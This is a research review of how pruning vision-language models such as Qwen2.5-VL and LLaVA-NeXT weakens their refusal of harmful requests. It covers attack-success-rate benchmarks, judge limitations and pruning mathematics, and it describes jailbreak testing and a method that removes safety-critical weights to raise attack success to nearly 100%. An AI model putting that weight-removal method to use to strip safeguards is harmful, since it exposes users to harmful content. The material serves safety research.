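# Safety loss in pruned vision-language models, and its repair by restoring attention heads and neurons

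## Vision-language models, pruning and the measurement of refusal

A large vision-language model (LVLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and writes text in reply. It has billions of numerical weights, and running it takes more memory and computing power than many devices have. Pruning reduces these requirements by removing parts of a trained model, usually by setting many of its weights to zero. Developers judge a pruned model mainly by its utility, meaning its performance on ordinary, harmless tasks. A pruned model can keep most of its utility and still refuse fewer harmful requests than the original.

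Li, Yi and colleagues (2025) pruned six large vision-language models of 7 to 11 billion weights, and all six gave more unsafe answers afterwards. *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* also proposes a repair of the same name (HSR), which ranks a model's attention heads by their contribution to refusal and restores a small number of pruned weights in the top-ranked heads.

### The three parts of an LVLM

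The vision encoder turns an image into a sequence of vectors called visual tokens. The connector, also called an adapter or projector, maps these vectors into the space the language model uses to represent words. The language model then processes them together with the user's text and predicts its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

*Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (Elluru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a vision-language model as three components in sequence. An encoder $f_v$ maps the image $x_v$ to visual tokens $Z_v = f_v(x_v)$, a connector $g$ maps these to $H_v = g(Z_v)$, and the language model computes the probability of each next token from $H_v$ and the text so far. In LLaVA, a much-studied open family of models, the connector can be a single matrix $W_p$, so that $H_v = Z_v W_p$, and its output goes before the user's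 words.

The parts differ greatly in size. These are the figures that Li and colleagues give for their six models, along with the layout of the attention heads:

| Model | Share of weights in language model | Share in vision encoder | Layers | Heads per layer | Key/value heads per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 85.27% | 8.16% | 28 | 28 | 4 |
| Qwen2-VL | 85.28% | 8.15% | 28 | 28 | 4 |
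| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 95.41% | 4.30% | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 95.71% | 4.01% | 32 | 32 | 8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3 | 96.12% | 3.63% | 32 | 32 | 8 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 91.61% | 8.09% | 40 | 32 | 8 |

Since the language model holds 85% to 96% of the weights, Li and colleagues prune only that part and leave the encoder and connector intact. Setting half of the language model's weights to zero removes at most about 43% of all the weights in Qwen2.5-VL and at most 48% in LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3. Elluru and colleagues compress the encoder and connector in part of their work, so the damaged parts are not always the same in the two studies.

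### Attention heads

The language model is a stack of layers. Each layer has a feed-forward block, which processes every position in the input separately, and an attention block, which moves information between positions. The attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. One head might carry information from a noun early in a request to the final position, where the model starts its answer.

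A head has a query matrix, a key matrix and a value matrix. It multiplies the vector at each position by all three, which yields a query, a key and a value for that position. It then compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and the earlier ones, converts the comparisons into proportions that add up to one (the softmax function does this), and sums the values in those proportions. For head $i$:

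$$h_i = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_i K_i^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V_i$$

Here $Q_i$, $K_i$ and $V_i$ contain the queries, keys and values of all positions, and $d$ is the length of one query vector. An output matrix combines the results of all the heads in the layer.

Five of the six models save memory through grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head. With $n$ query heads and $n_{kv}$ key/value heads, each group contains $g = n/n_{kv}$ query heads. The group size is seven in the two Qwen models and four in Llama-3.2-Vision and the LLaVA-NeXT models built on Mistral and Llama 3. LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna has no sharing. When pruning or repair changes a query matrix in Qwen2.5-VL, it directly affects one head, while a change to a key or value matrix affects seven.

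Li and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a single entry of a weight matrix. In most writing on neural networks, a neuron is a whole unit with many incoming weights, so "weight" is a clearer word for what they prune and restore.

### Kinds of pruning and their savings

The most flexible kind of pruning removes individual weights anywhere in the model. It scores each weight by its importance to the model's output on a small calibration set, then sets the lowest-scoring weights to zero. Li and colleagues use 128 calibration examples, or 100 for Llama-3.2-Vision because they had limited computing resources. The share of weights set to zero is called the sparsity, and their experiments most often use 50%.

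A weight set to zero still takes up as much memory in an ordinary matrix as any other number, and the processor still multiplies by it. To save memory, software has to store only the remaining weights, with a record of their positions. For 16-bit weights at 50% sparsity, the remaining weights take up an average of 8 bits per original position and a simple map of positions adds 1 more, so storage falls from 16 bits per position to 9. Running the model faster also requires special software or hardware.

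2:4 pruning keeps two of every four neighbouring weights, so its sparsity is always 50%. Locating each kept weight within its group takes two bits, which again brings storage to 9 bits per original position. The regular pattern also lets some hardware skip the zeros. However, the method must delete two weights from a group even when all four are important, and keep two even when none are. Li and colleagues call this "structured" pruning, but many other writers call it "semi-structured" and use "structured" only for the removal of larger pieces.

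Structured pruning can remove channels, which correspond to whole rows or columns of a matrix, or complete layers. This leaves a smaller model made of dense matrices, which needs less memory and runs faster on standard hardware. However, removing single weights tends to preserve performance better at high sparsity.

Image-token pruning discards some of the visual tokens, so the language model has fewer positions to process. This saves computation and the working memory that holds keys and values for each position. It removes no weights, so the stored model stays the same size.

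Li and colleagues report no measurements of memory or speed. They use the number of weights that stay at zero to argue that the repair requires little extra memory or computation.

### Where refusal comes from

Developers teach a language model to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it on examples or human preferences that favour refusal. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) note in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* that this safety training usually happens before a vision encoder is attached. The LVLM inherits its refusals from the language model, and later training on images and text often changes the weights that safety training adjusted.

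To isolate the effect of that later training, Zong and colleagues sent the same text-only prompts to language models before and after it. Vicuna-v1.5-7B failed to refuse 9.5% of the unsafe questions in XSTest, a set that mixes harmful questions with harmless ones that sound alarming. LLaVA-v1.5-7B, built from Vicuna, failed to refuse 26.5%. It also answered 91.2% of the harmless questions, up from Vicuna's 74%, so the training had made the model more compliant in general. Harmful training data was part of the cause. An automatic classifier flagged 247 harmful examples, but retraining without them lowered the failure rate on unsafe questions only to 22.5%, which suggests that even benign image-and-text training erodes refusal.

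Adding an image to the prompt weakens safety further. In the 2025 Amazon study *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on harmful questions that make sense without the accompanying picture. The model gave unsafe answers to 61.53% of them with the picture, 56.87% with a blank image, 5.52% with a written caption instead of an image, and 1.91% with the question alone. The researchers found that the model's internal representations of inputs with an image are separate from those of the text inputs on which the language model learned to refuse. When they shifted the representations back toward those of text during inference, the unsafe rate fell to as little as 3.15%. This is fairly good evidence that the separation weakens refusal, at least in the LLaVA-type models they studied.

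How much of a language model's refusal remains in the LVLM built on it depends on how the LVLM is trained. In *SafeBench*, Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared six groups of LVLMs and their language models and found the LVLM less safe in every case except Yi-VL-6B. Qwen2-7B was safer than its predecessor Qwen-7B, but Qwen2-VL-7B was less safe than the LVLM built on Qwen-7B. LVLMs therefore differ widely in how safe they are before pruning. In Li and colleagues' tests, the six unpruned models' average rates of unsafe responses to harmful prompts ranged from 1.88% to 15.30%.

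### Calibration data and test prompts

For calibration, Li and colleagues use the training part of VLGuard, a dataset Zong and colleagues built to make LVLMs safer. It has 2,000 images, 977 harmful and 1,023 safe. GPT-4 with vision wrote about 3,000 instruction-response pairs, one for each harmful image and two for each safe image, one with a safe instruction and one with an unsafe instruction. Li and colleagues use the safe images with safe instructions as the utility set, to measure what matters for ordinary tasks, and the harmful images with refusals as the safety set.

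Li and colleagues' description of the dataset differs from the original in two details. They list 977 safe and 1,023 unsafe examples, the reverse of the original counts, most likely because someone swapped the labels. This would hardly matter with samples of 128 or fewer. They also describe the safety set as harmful images with harmful instructions, whereas Zong and colleagues only required an instruction about the harmful image, so in some examples only the image may be harmful.

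The test prompts come from two other datasets, SafeBench and Ch3Ef. SafeBench holds 2,300 harmful requests in 23 subcategories, each paired with a generated image that matches its meaning. For experiments that need fewer resources, Ying and colleagues sampled 50 requests from each of ten subcategories. The 500 prompts that Li and colleagues call "safebench-mini" match that subset in size. *Assessment of Multimodal Large Language Models in Alignment with Human Values* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces Ch3Ef, which has 1,002 human-annotated samples. The harmlessness part of Ch3Ef covers discrimination, toxicity, illegal activities, harm and privacy.

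Shi and colleagues scored Ch3Ef as multiple choice, taking the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability. Li and colleagues let the model write its own answer and judge that, so their Ch3Ef scores can't be compared with the original ones. The prompts may also differ. The original harmlessness scores are consistent with a set of 355 samples, while Li and colleagues list 487 and drop 19 that contain several images, and their percentages are consistent with the remaining 468.

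### The attack success rate and its judge

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful prompts for which the judge labels the model's response unsafe. A lower ASR is safer. If 25 of 500 responses are unsafe, the ASR is 5%, which is the rate for unpruned Qwen2-VL on the SafeBench subset. With 500 prompts, a single response changes the ASR by 0.2 percentage points.

The judge in this case is *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, an 11-billion-weight LVLM that Meta fine-tuned to label prompts or responses "safe" or "unsafe" under 13 categories of hazard (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024). It accepts only one image per prompt, which is why the 19 samples were discarded. On Meta's internal test of responses, it caught 91.6% of the harmful ones, and 96.1% of those it flagged were harmful. Its F1 score, which combines the two rates, ranged from 0.995 for weapons of mass destruction to 0.698 for child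 sexual exploitation. It also flagged 1.6% of harmless responses, which matters for the safest models. Qwen2.5-VL starts with an ASR of 1.40% on the SafeBench subset, or seven responses. If the error rate carried over, the judge would flag about eight of 500 harmless responses by mistake.

A more serious limit is that the judge checks for harm but not for refusal. Suppose a model refuses 450 of 500 prompts and answers 50 harmfully. After pruning, it still answers 50 harmfully, but it refuses 350 and writes gibberish in response to the other 100. Its ASR is 10% both times, yet genuine refusals have dropped from 90% to 70%. Elluru and colleagues address this by scoring coherence as well as safety and counting genuine refusals, incoherent failures and harmful compliance separately. An older method, which looks for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", overstates ASR because it counts gibberish,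 which contains no such phrase, as a successful attack.

Absolute ASR values are hard to compare between papers. Ying and colleagues had five language models discuss each response and vote, and obtained 25.8% for Qwen2-VL-7B on their 500 prompts, whereas Li and colleagues report 5.0%. The studies differ in decoding settings and perhaps in the exact prompts. The vote agreed closely with human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), so Llama Guard may well be the more lenient judge. Comparisons of a model before and after pruning, under one judge, are much more reliable.

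It is also unclear how much of the measured refusal depends on vision. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that in many multimodal safety benchmarks the text reveals the risk in the image, so a model can refuse based on the text alone. SafeBench fits that description, since each of its requests is harmful as written.

### Utility and excessive refusal

Li and colleagues measure utility with 4,329 multiple-choice questions about images from MMBench, scored by accuracy, and 5,349 questions about scanned documents from DocVQA, scored by average normalized Levenshtein similarity (ANLS). ANLS gives partial credit for near misses. An answer of "1991" where the document has "1997" differs in one character of four and scores 0.75, while an answer that is mostly wrong scores 0.

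Neither test contains harmless requests that sound dangerous. *USB* (2025), a safety benchmark for multimodal models, argues for measuring both compliance with harmful requests and oversensitivity to harmless ones. Without the second measurement, a repair that made a model refuse innocent questions about kitchen knives could look successful, because it would lower the ASR and barely change the MMBench and DocVQA scores.

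## How much safety is lost when a vision-language model is pruned

Most experiments on this question use Wanda, a pruning method that scores each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of its input on the calibration set. Li and colleagues used Wanda to remove half of the language-model weights from their six LVLMs and compared the models' answers to harmful prompts before and after. In the table, ASR is the average across SafeBench and Ch3Ef, and utility is the average across MMBench and DocVQA.

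| Model | ASR, unpruned | ASR, pruned | Rise in points | Utility, unpruned | Utility, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 6.77% | 22.24% | 15.47 | 85.92 | 76.10 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.88% | 14.47% | 12.59 | 90.76 | 88.56 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 2.69% | 8.98% | 6.29 | 76.44 | 67.39 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3 | 12.85% | 17.71% | 4.86 | 75.92 | 70.66 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 14.69% | 17.60% | 2.91 | 70.21 | 65.17 |
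| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 15.30% | 18.12% | 2.82 | 71.06 | 64.98 |

Unsafe answers became more common in all six models and on both benchmarks, so chance can hardly explain the overall pattern. (For LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna, Li and colleagues also list a rise of 2.72 points, but their own averages differ by 2.82.)

The three models with the lowest ASR before pruning lost the most safety. Qwen2.5-VL is the most worrying case. Its ASR corresponds to 18 unsafe answers out of 968 before pruning and 139 after, but its utility fell by only 2.2 points, so a developer who tested only ordinary tasks would have thought the model was in good condition. Qwen2-VL and Llama-3.2-Vision also lost 9 to 10 points of utility, which would have given some warning.

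The losses in the LLaVA-NeXT models are less certain. LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna gave only 27 more unsafe answers out of 968, and each result comes from a single pruning run. The choice of calibration examples can shift such results. *Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining* (Li, Wang and Duan, 2026) tested its own pruning method six times on Qwen2-VL, each time with 128 calibration examples. The safety scores varied modestly at 20% sparsity and much more at 50%. The measured loss also depends on the benchmark. The ASR of LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3 rose by 1.6 points on SafeBench and by 8.1 on Ch3Ef.

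In one example, Li and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL how to create a fake investment opportunity to scam people. The unpruned model refused and suggested legitimate ways to build wealth. The pruned model still gave a disclaimer that fraud is illegal and unethical, but then listed steps for committing it, including creating a false company.

Text-only models also lose safety when pruned. When Li and colleagues pruned two of them with Wanda at 50% sparsity and sent them 100 harmful requests, unsafe answers rose from 0 to 6 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4 to 23 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) reports that removing whole layers also reduced the share of unsafe prompts that small text-only models refused, from 66–97% to 29–51%.

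### Sparsity and pruning method

Li and colleagues also pruned Qwen2-VL with Wanda at three levels of sparsity:

| Sparsity | ASR | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 6.77% | 85.92 |
| 40% | 10.69% | 82.79 |
| 50% | 22.24% | 76.10 |
| 60% | 27.05% | 48.17 |

At 40% sparsity, the attack success rate (ASR) is already more than 1.5 times that of the unpruned model, while utility has fallen by 3.1 points. Going from 40% to 50% sparsity raises the ASR by another 11.6 points and lowers utility by 6.7. Going from 50% to 60% raises the ASR by only 4.8 points but lowers utility by 27.9. The ASR may rise more slowly in this last step because a model this badly damaged probably fails to write some of the harmful answers it would otherwise have given, although Li and colleagues did not check the answers for coherence.

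Safety loss depends heavily on the pruning method. Li and colleagues compared Wanda with SNIP and SparseGPT on Qwen2.5-VL at 50% sparsity. SNIP uses gradients to estimate how much the model's error would grow without each weight. SparseGPT estimates how much removing each weight would disturb a layer's output, and in its usual form it adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. The ASR was 14.47% with Wanda, 6.36% with SNIP and 3.10% with SparseGPT. Utility was 88.56, 88.74 and 87.26 respectively, so the safest method by a wide margin also had the lowest utility. With SparseGPT, the pruned model gave about 30 unsafe answers out of 968, compared with 18 for the unpruned model. Llama Guard 3 Vision sometimes flags safe answers as unsafe, so a difference of 12 is barely measurable.

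However, SparseGPT does not always preserve safety. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. SparseGPT raised the ASR from 7.7% to 17.3% when it removed half the weights. Magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, lowered it to 5.7% at the same sparsity. But the magnitude-pruned model's average score on ordinary benchmarks fell from 71.2 to 24.6, and it solved none of the problems in a coding test and a mathematics test, so its low ASR is more likely due to damage than to better refusal.

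### Refusal, incoherent output and compliance

Elluru and colleagues built VLMSafe-420, a benchmark of 420 harmful inputs, each with a matched harmless version. The text is harmful in 226 of them. Another 150 combine a harmful image with a neutral prompt, such as a request to describe the picture, and 44 have harmful text inside the image. They ran the benchmark on LLaVA-v1.6-13B and used another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to judge whether each response was a refusal and whether it was coherent.

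| Compression | Genuine refusal | Compliance | Incoherent output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 61.0% | 0.0% |
| Wanda, 10% | 37.0% | 61.6% | 1.4% |
| Wanda, 20% | 35.6% | 62.3% | 2.1% |
| Wanda, 30% | 31.7% | 64.4% | 3.8% |
| Wanda, 50% | 22.0% | 56.1% | 22.0% |
| 4-bit quantization | 33.9% | 64.2% | 1.9% |

Up to 30% sparsity, the model refuses a little less and complies a little more at each step. Between 30% and 50%, many of its responses stop making sense. At 50%, it has lost more than 40% of its original refusals, but it complies less often than the unpruned model.

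If a judge with only two labels had scored these responses and counted the incoherent ones as safe, the ASR would have fallen from 61.0% to 56.1%, and pruning would have seemed to improve safety slightly.

Such a judge would also rank the last two rows of the table in the wrong order. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits instead of removing it. At 4 bits per weight, it saves more memory than 50% sparsity, and here it also preserved far more refusals. But the quantized model's 64.2% compliance would make it look more dangerous than the pruned model. Text-only results also suggest that quantization does fairly little harm. In *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5 models with more than 1.5 billion weights lost less than 2% of their trustworthiness score at low bit widths.

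Under VLMSafe-420's judging protocol, "incoherent output" covers only responses that the judge considered both a refusal and incoherent. Everything else that was not a genuine refusal counted as "compliance", including any gibberish that did not resemble a refusal. Incoherence at 50% sparsity may therefore exceed 22%, and coherent harmful compliance may be below 56.1%. Compliance is also not always dangerous, since the unpruned model usually just described the harmful image for the 150 inputs with neutral prompts. If all refusals came from the other 270 inputs, the model refused about 61% of those before pruning and 34% at 50% sparsity.

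In *Beyond Perplexity*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) had already found the same measurement problem in text-only models. They pruned LLaMA-2 and Tülu-2 models with four methods at 10% to 60% sparsity. As the models' English broke down, automatic classifiers rated it as less toxic. After heavy magnitude pruning, the toxicity scores were close to zero because the output was no longer language. Incoherent text can't lower bias scores in the same way when a model has to choose between fixed answers, and in such tests social bias stayed the same or grew under every method except magnitude pruning. The changes also differed between protected groups without a clear pattern. The study measured toxicity and bias rather than refusal, so it is more useful for deciding how to measure compressed models than for estimating how many requests they refuse.

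Judges can also make the opposite mistake and mark harmless responses as unsafe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), a text-only version of Llama Guard marked many one-character answers to harmful questions as unsafe. Fine-tuning had made those models incoherent, but pruned models could trigger the same error. Another automatic judge, tested on compressed models in *UniComp* (2026), matched the reference labels for only 61.5% of responses to jailbreaks.

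Where pruning made the answers incoherent, Li and colleagues' ASR could therefore be too low or too high. The error is probably small for Qwen2.5-VL, which still scored 91.97 on DocVQA after Wanda pruning, down from 94.51. DocVQA requires written answers, though only short ones. The MMBench score is weaker evidence of coherence because the test is multiple-choice, and *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that a compressed text-only model can choose the right option in such a test and still fail to answer the same question directly. The ASR for Qwen2-VL is more doubtful, since its DocVQA score fell from 89.14 to 76.27.

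### Experiments in which pruning raised safety

Some researchers have found that pruning makes models safer, though the best-known result concerns text-only models. *Pruning for Protection* (Hasan, Rugina and Wang, 2024) used Wanda to remove 10%, 20% or 30% of the weights in the attention layers of LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2, then tested the models on 225 harmful tasks placed in ten jailbreak prompts. LLaMA-2 Chat, the safest of the three before pruning, improved the most, and its refusal rate rose by an average of 8.5% across five categories of task. The benefit peaked at 20% sparsity, and at 30% the model resisted jailbreaks less well than the unpruned model. Vicuna improved moderately and Mistral hardly at all.

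Incoherent output can't explain this gain, because the judge counted a response as a refusal only if the model declined the task, and counted irrelevant or inadequate attempts as successful jailbreaks. LLaMA-2 Chat also kept most of its ability, scoring 47.49 on the MMLU knowledge test at 20% sparsity, against 48.32 before pruning. Hasan and colleagues found that the pruned model's attention stayed more on the harmful task and less on the jailbreak text around it, and this effect also peaked at 20%. This could plausibly explain better resistance to jailbreaks, but it gives little reason to expect more refusals when a harmful request has no jailbreak text around it.

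Li, Wang and Duan provide the closest comparison for LVLMs. They tested five models on three benchmarks: FigStep, which presents harmful requests as text in images; MM-SafetyBench, which combines harmful phrases with generated pictures; and a 280-prompt version of JailbreakV-28K, which applies jailbreaks developed for text-only models to LVLMs. Every model in the table, pruned or not, received a safety prompt telling it to answer harmful content with only an apology. The figures are defence rates, the percentage of responses that Llama Guard 2 labelled safe, averaged over the three benchmarks. The ASR is 100 minus the defence rate.

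| Model | Unpruned | Magnitude, 20% | SparseGPT, 20% | Wanda, 20% | Magnitude, 50% | SparseGPT, 50% | Wanda, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | 78.0 | 73.9 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 70.3 | 71.1 | 70.4 |
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B | 86.6 | 80.3 | 87.3 | 80.5 | 87.8 | 95.5 | 94.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.6 | 88.0 | 91.7 | 92.0 | 92.7 | 79.9 | 89.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 82.8 | 73.8 | 83.5 | 82.8 | 74.8 | 86.0 | 79.5 |
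| LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-13B | 87.8 | 89.1 | 86.4 | 87.4 | 89.7 | 89.9 | 92.0 |

Light pruning did not consistently improve safety. With Wanda at 20% sparsity, two models gained less than two points, two barely changed and InstructBLIP lost six. Elluru and colleagues also found fewer genuine refusals at 10% and 20% sparsity, though most of their inputs were not jailbreaks.

At 50% sparsity, the average defence rate rose in eight of the fifteen combinations of model and method and fell in seven. All three methods made LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral less safe and InstructBLIP safer. Even for a single pruned model, the rate often rose on one benchmark and fell on another. After Wanda pruning, LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral's defence rate fell from 82.0% to 57.2% on FigStep but rose from 60.4% to 71.8% on JailbreakV-28K. After SparseGPT pruning, Qwen2-VL-7B's rate fell from 93.6% to 60.0% on JailbreakV-28K but rose by four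 points on MM-SafetyBench.

These results are hard to reconcile with the ranking of models in Li and colleagues' tests, where Qwen2-VL lost the most safety under Wanda and LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral (another name for LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral) lost among the least. In Li, Wang and Duan's tests with the safety prompt, Qwen2-VL-7B's average defence rate fell by less than one point, while LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral's fell by nearly eight. The prompt may have made up for some of the refusals that Qwen2-VL lost, but Li, Wang and Duan did not report results for the pruned LVLMs without it. The two groups also used different test prompts and judges. On FigStep alone, Qwen2-VL-7B still lost 14 points, close to the loss that Li and colleagues measured.

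### Whether incoherence explains the gains

The most direct clue comes from LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-13B, which both studies tested after using Wanda to remove half the weights. Li, Wang and Duan found that the average defence rate rose by 4.2 points. Elluru and colleagues found that compliance on VLMSafe-420 fell by 4.9 points, but this was because the model's output was incoherent, and genuine refusal had dropped sharply. The higher defence rate may well have the same cause. The comparison is not conclusive, since only Li, Wang and Duan used a safety prompt and the two studies used different test inputs.

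Li, Wang and Duan attribute the safety gains from one version of their pruning method largely to lost ability. In that version, they used a general prompt instead of a safety prompt to choose which weights to remove. Qwen2-VL-7B at 50% sparsity then defended against 100% of FigStep and 99.8% of MM-SafetyBench, but its accuracy on TextVQA, a test of reading text in images, was 68.9%, compared with 81.4% when they used the safety prompt.

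Damage does not always raise the defence rate, though. Li, Wang and Duan tested the text-only Vicuna-7B-v1.5 on Hasan and colleagues' jailbreaks without a safety prompt. After Wanda removed half the model's weights, its accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 63.9% to 55.6%, and its defence rate fell from 5.4% to 1.7%. General incoherence also doesn't explain LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral's results well, because gibberish answers should have raised its score on FigStep as well as on JailbreakV-28K. Pruning may instead have weakened that model's ability to follow complicated jailbreaks while leaving it able to read and obey a simple harmful request in an image.

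LLaMA-2 Chat fits the incoherence explanation better. On the same jailbreaks, Li, Wang and Duan found that pruning the model with Wanda raised its defence rate from 69.6% to 72.0% at 20% sparsity and to 75.2% at 50%. Hasan and colleagues, who counted failed attempts as successful jailbreaks, found that the benefit disappeared at 30%. Their stricter scoring may explain the difference, but the pruned models also differed, because Hasan and colleagues pruned only the attention layers in their main experiments.

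Li, Wang and Duan had people review a tenth of the MM-SafetyBench responses from Qwen2-VL-7B after pruning with their own method. At 20% sparsity, the reviewers found false alarms in several categories, with rates of up to 33.3% for economic harm. In some of these cases, Llama Guard 2 had labelled a response unsafe when the model had only repeated the text in the image. They give no figure for incoherent output labelled as safe, which is the more important error here, so it is unclear how much of InstructBLIP's gain comes from real refusals.

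### Newer models

No published work appears to measure refusal in weight-pruned LVLMs newer than the Qwen2.5-VL generation. Elluru and colleagues also compressed Qwen3-VL-2B, but only to study how its internal features changed. *Still There, No Longer Seen* (2026) covers Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, but it studies compression of image tokens, not weights, and failures on visual tasks. The older results are a poor guide to how much safety these newer models would lose, since changing only the pruning method moved Qwen2.5-VL's attack success rate from 3.10% to 14.47%.

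## Why pruning scores remove weights that refusal depends on

Wanda, SparseGPT and SNIP each score a weight by estimating how much damage deleting it would do on the calibration set. In Li and colleagues' experiments, this set contains only harmless examples. A weight that matters only when the model refuses a harmful request has little effect on these examples, so it can get a low score and be removed.

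It is less clear how much of the safety loss this mismatch explains. Perhaps refusal depends on a few weights that do little else, and pruning deletes them. Or perhaps pruning causes small errors throughout the model that add up until refusal fails. Restoring a few weights is a much more promising repair in the first case.

### Three estimates of the damage

In a linear layer with weight matrix $W$, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, $y_i = \sum_j W_{ij} x_j$. Setting $W_{ij}$ to zero changes output $i$ by $W_{ij} x_j$ at every token. If $X_j$ is the list of values that input $j$ takes over all calibration tokens, the squared changes add up to $W_{ij}^2 \lVert X_j \rVert_2^2$. The Wanda score is the square root of this sum:

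$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced Wanda in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* because magnitude pruning, which considers only $|W_{ij}|$, works badly on large language models. A few inputs in these models are about 100 times larger than the rest, so a small weight on one of them can matter more than a large weight elsewhere. Wanda compares each weight only with the others in its row, which feed the same output. At 50% sparsity, it therefore removes half of each output's weights and leaves the rest unchanged.

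The score gives the exact error for one deletion, but not for several. If Wanda deletes weights $j$ and $k$ from the same row, the squared error is $S_{ij}^2 + S_{ik}^2 + 2W_{ij}W_{ik}(X_j \cdot X_k)$. The last term can make the error larger or smaller, but Wanda ignores it.

SparseGPT takes these relationships between inputs into account. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, look for a mask $M$ of zeros and ones, together with new values $\widehat{W}$ for the remaining weights, that keep the layer's output as close as possible to the original:

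$$\min_{M,\widehat{W}} \lVert WX - (M \odot \widehat{W})X \rVert_2^2$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. An exact solution would take far too long, so SparseGPT works through the columns of the matrix and approximates it. For each weight $w_m$ in a row, it calculates the error $\varepsilon_m$ of deleting that weight and the change $\delta_m$ to the other weights that best compensates:

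$$\varepsilon_m = \frac{w_m^2}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}}, \qquad \delta_m = -\frac{w_m}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}} H^{-1}_{:,m}$$

The matrix $H = XX^{\top}$ contains the product of every pair of inputs, summed over the calibration tokens. If the sums for pairs of different inputs were zero, $\varepsilon_m$ would be the square of the Wanda score, as Sun and colleagues show. When inputs are related, the error is smaller because other weights can replace part of the removed weight's contribution.

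Suppose two inputs each have a norm of 1 on the calibration data, and their inner product is 0.9. Deleting a weight of 0.4 on the first input would cause a squared error of 0.16, but SparseGPT reduces this to 0.03 by raising the weight on the second input by 0.36. This correction relies on the two inputs rising and falling together, which they may not do on harmful prompts. If their inner product on those prompts is zero and their norms are still 1, the squared error is 0.29, higher than the 0.16 without the correction.

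Wanda and SparseGPT both measure error in the output of a single layer. SNIP instead estimates the effect on the model's final answer. It uses the loss $\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(x_{\text{response}} \mid x_{\text{prompt}})$, which is low when the model assigns a high probability to the reference response. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with a weight, so multiplying it by the weight approximates the effect of setting that weight to zero. Li and colleagues use the version from Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*:

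$$I_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left| W_{ij} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial W_{ij}} \right|$$

Here $D$ is the calibration set. Taking the absolute value for each example before averaging prevents a rise in loss on one example from cancelling a fall on another. The approximation works best for small changes, but deleting a weight can be a large change. Like Wanda, SNIP scores each deletion separately.

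Sun and colleagues calibrated Wanda and SparseGPT on 128 passages of web text. Li and colleagues used harmless image-and-text examples, and for Wanda and SparseGPT they counted only the inputs recorded during the response. With either kind of data, pruning is meant to preserve the weights that ordinary behaviour depends on, so refusals survive only to the extent that they depend on the same weights.

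### A weight that matters only on harmful prompts

For example, a weight of 0.4 whose input has a norm of 0.2 on the harmless calibration data gets a Wanda score of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. If the cutoff for its row is 0.3, Wanda deletes it. If the same input has a norm of 5 on harmful prompts, the weight's score on those prompts would be 2.0. Deleting the weight would therefore change the layer's output 25 times as much on harmful prompts as on the calibration data.

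A high score on harmful prompts doesn't prove that a weight helps the model refuse. The weight's input might represent the topic of weapons, which the model needs both to answer a question about weapons and to decline it.

A weight has the same size on both kinds of data, so the mismatch affects its Wanda rank within a row only to the extent that harmful prompts change the relative strengths of the inputs. If every input were five times stronger on harmful prompts, Wanda would keep the same weights.

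### Refusal as the work of a few weights

Wei and colleagues are the main source for the idea that refusal depends on a small set of specialised weights. They worked with the text-only models Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-13B-chat and scored each weight twice with SNIP, once on harmful requests with refusals and once on harmless instructions. From the top $q$% of weights for safety, $S^s(q)$, they removed those in the top $p$% for utility, $S^u(p)$:

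$$S(p,q) = S^s(q) - S^u(p)$$

Deleting less than 3% of the 7B model's weights, chosen because they were important for safety but not for utility, raised the attack success rate (ASR) to nearly 100%, both on plain harmful prompts and under two kinds of attack. Average accuracy on six ordinary tasks fell from 0.58 but stayed above 0.50. When the researchers deleted the top safety weights without sparing those important for utility, accuracy fell to about 0.35. The weights with the highest safety scores are therefore often needed for ordinary tasks too.

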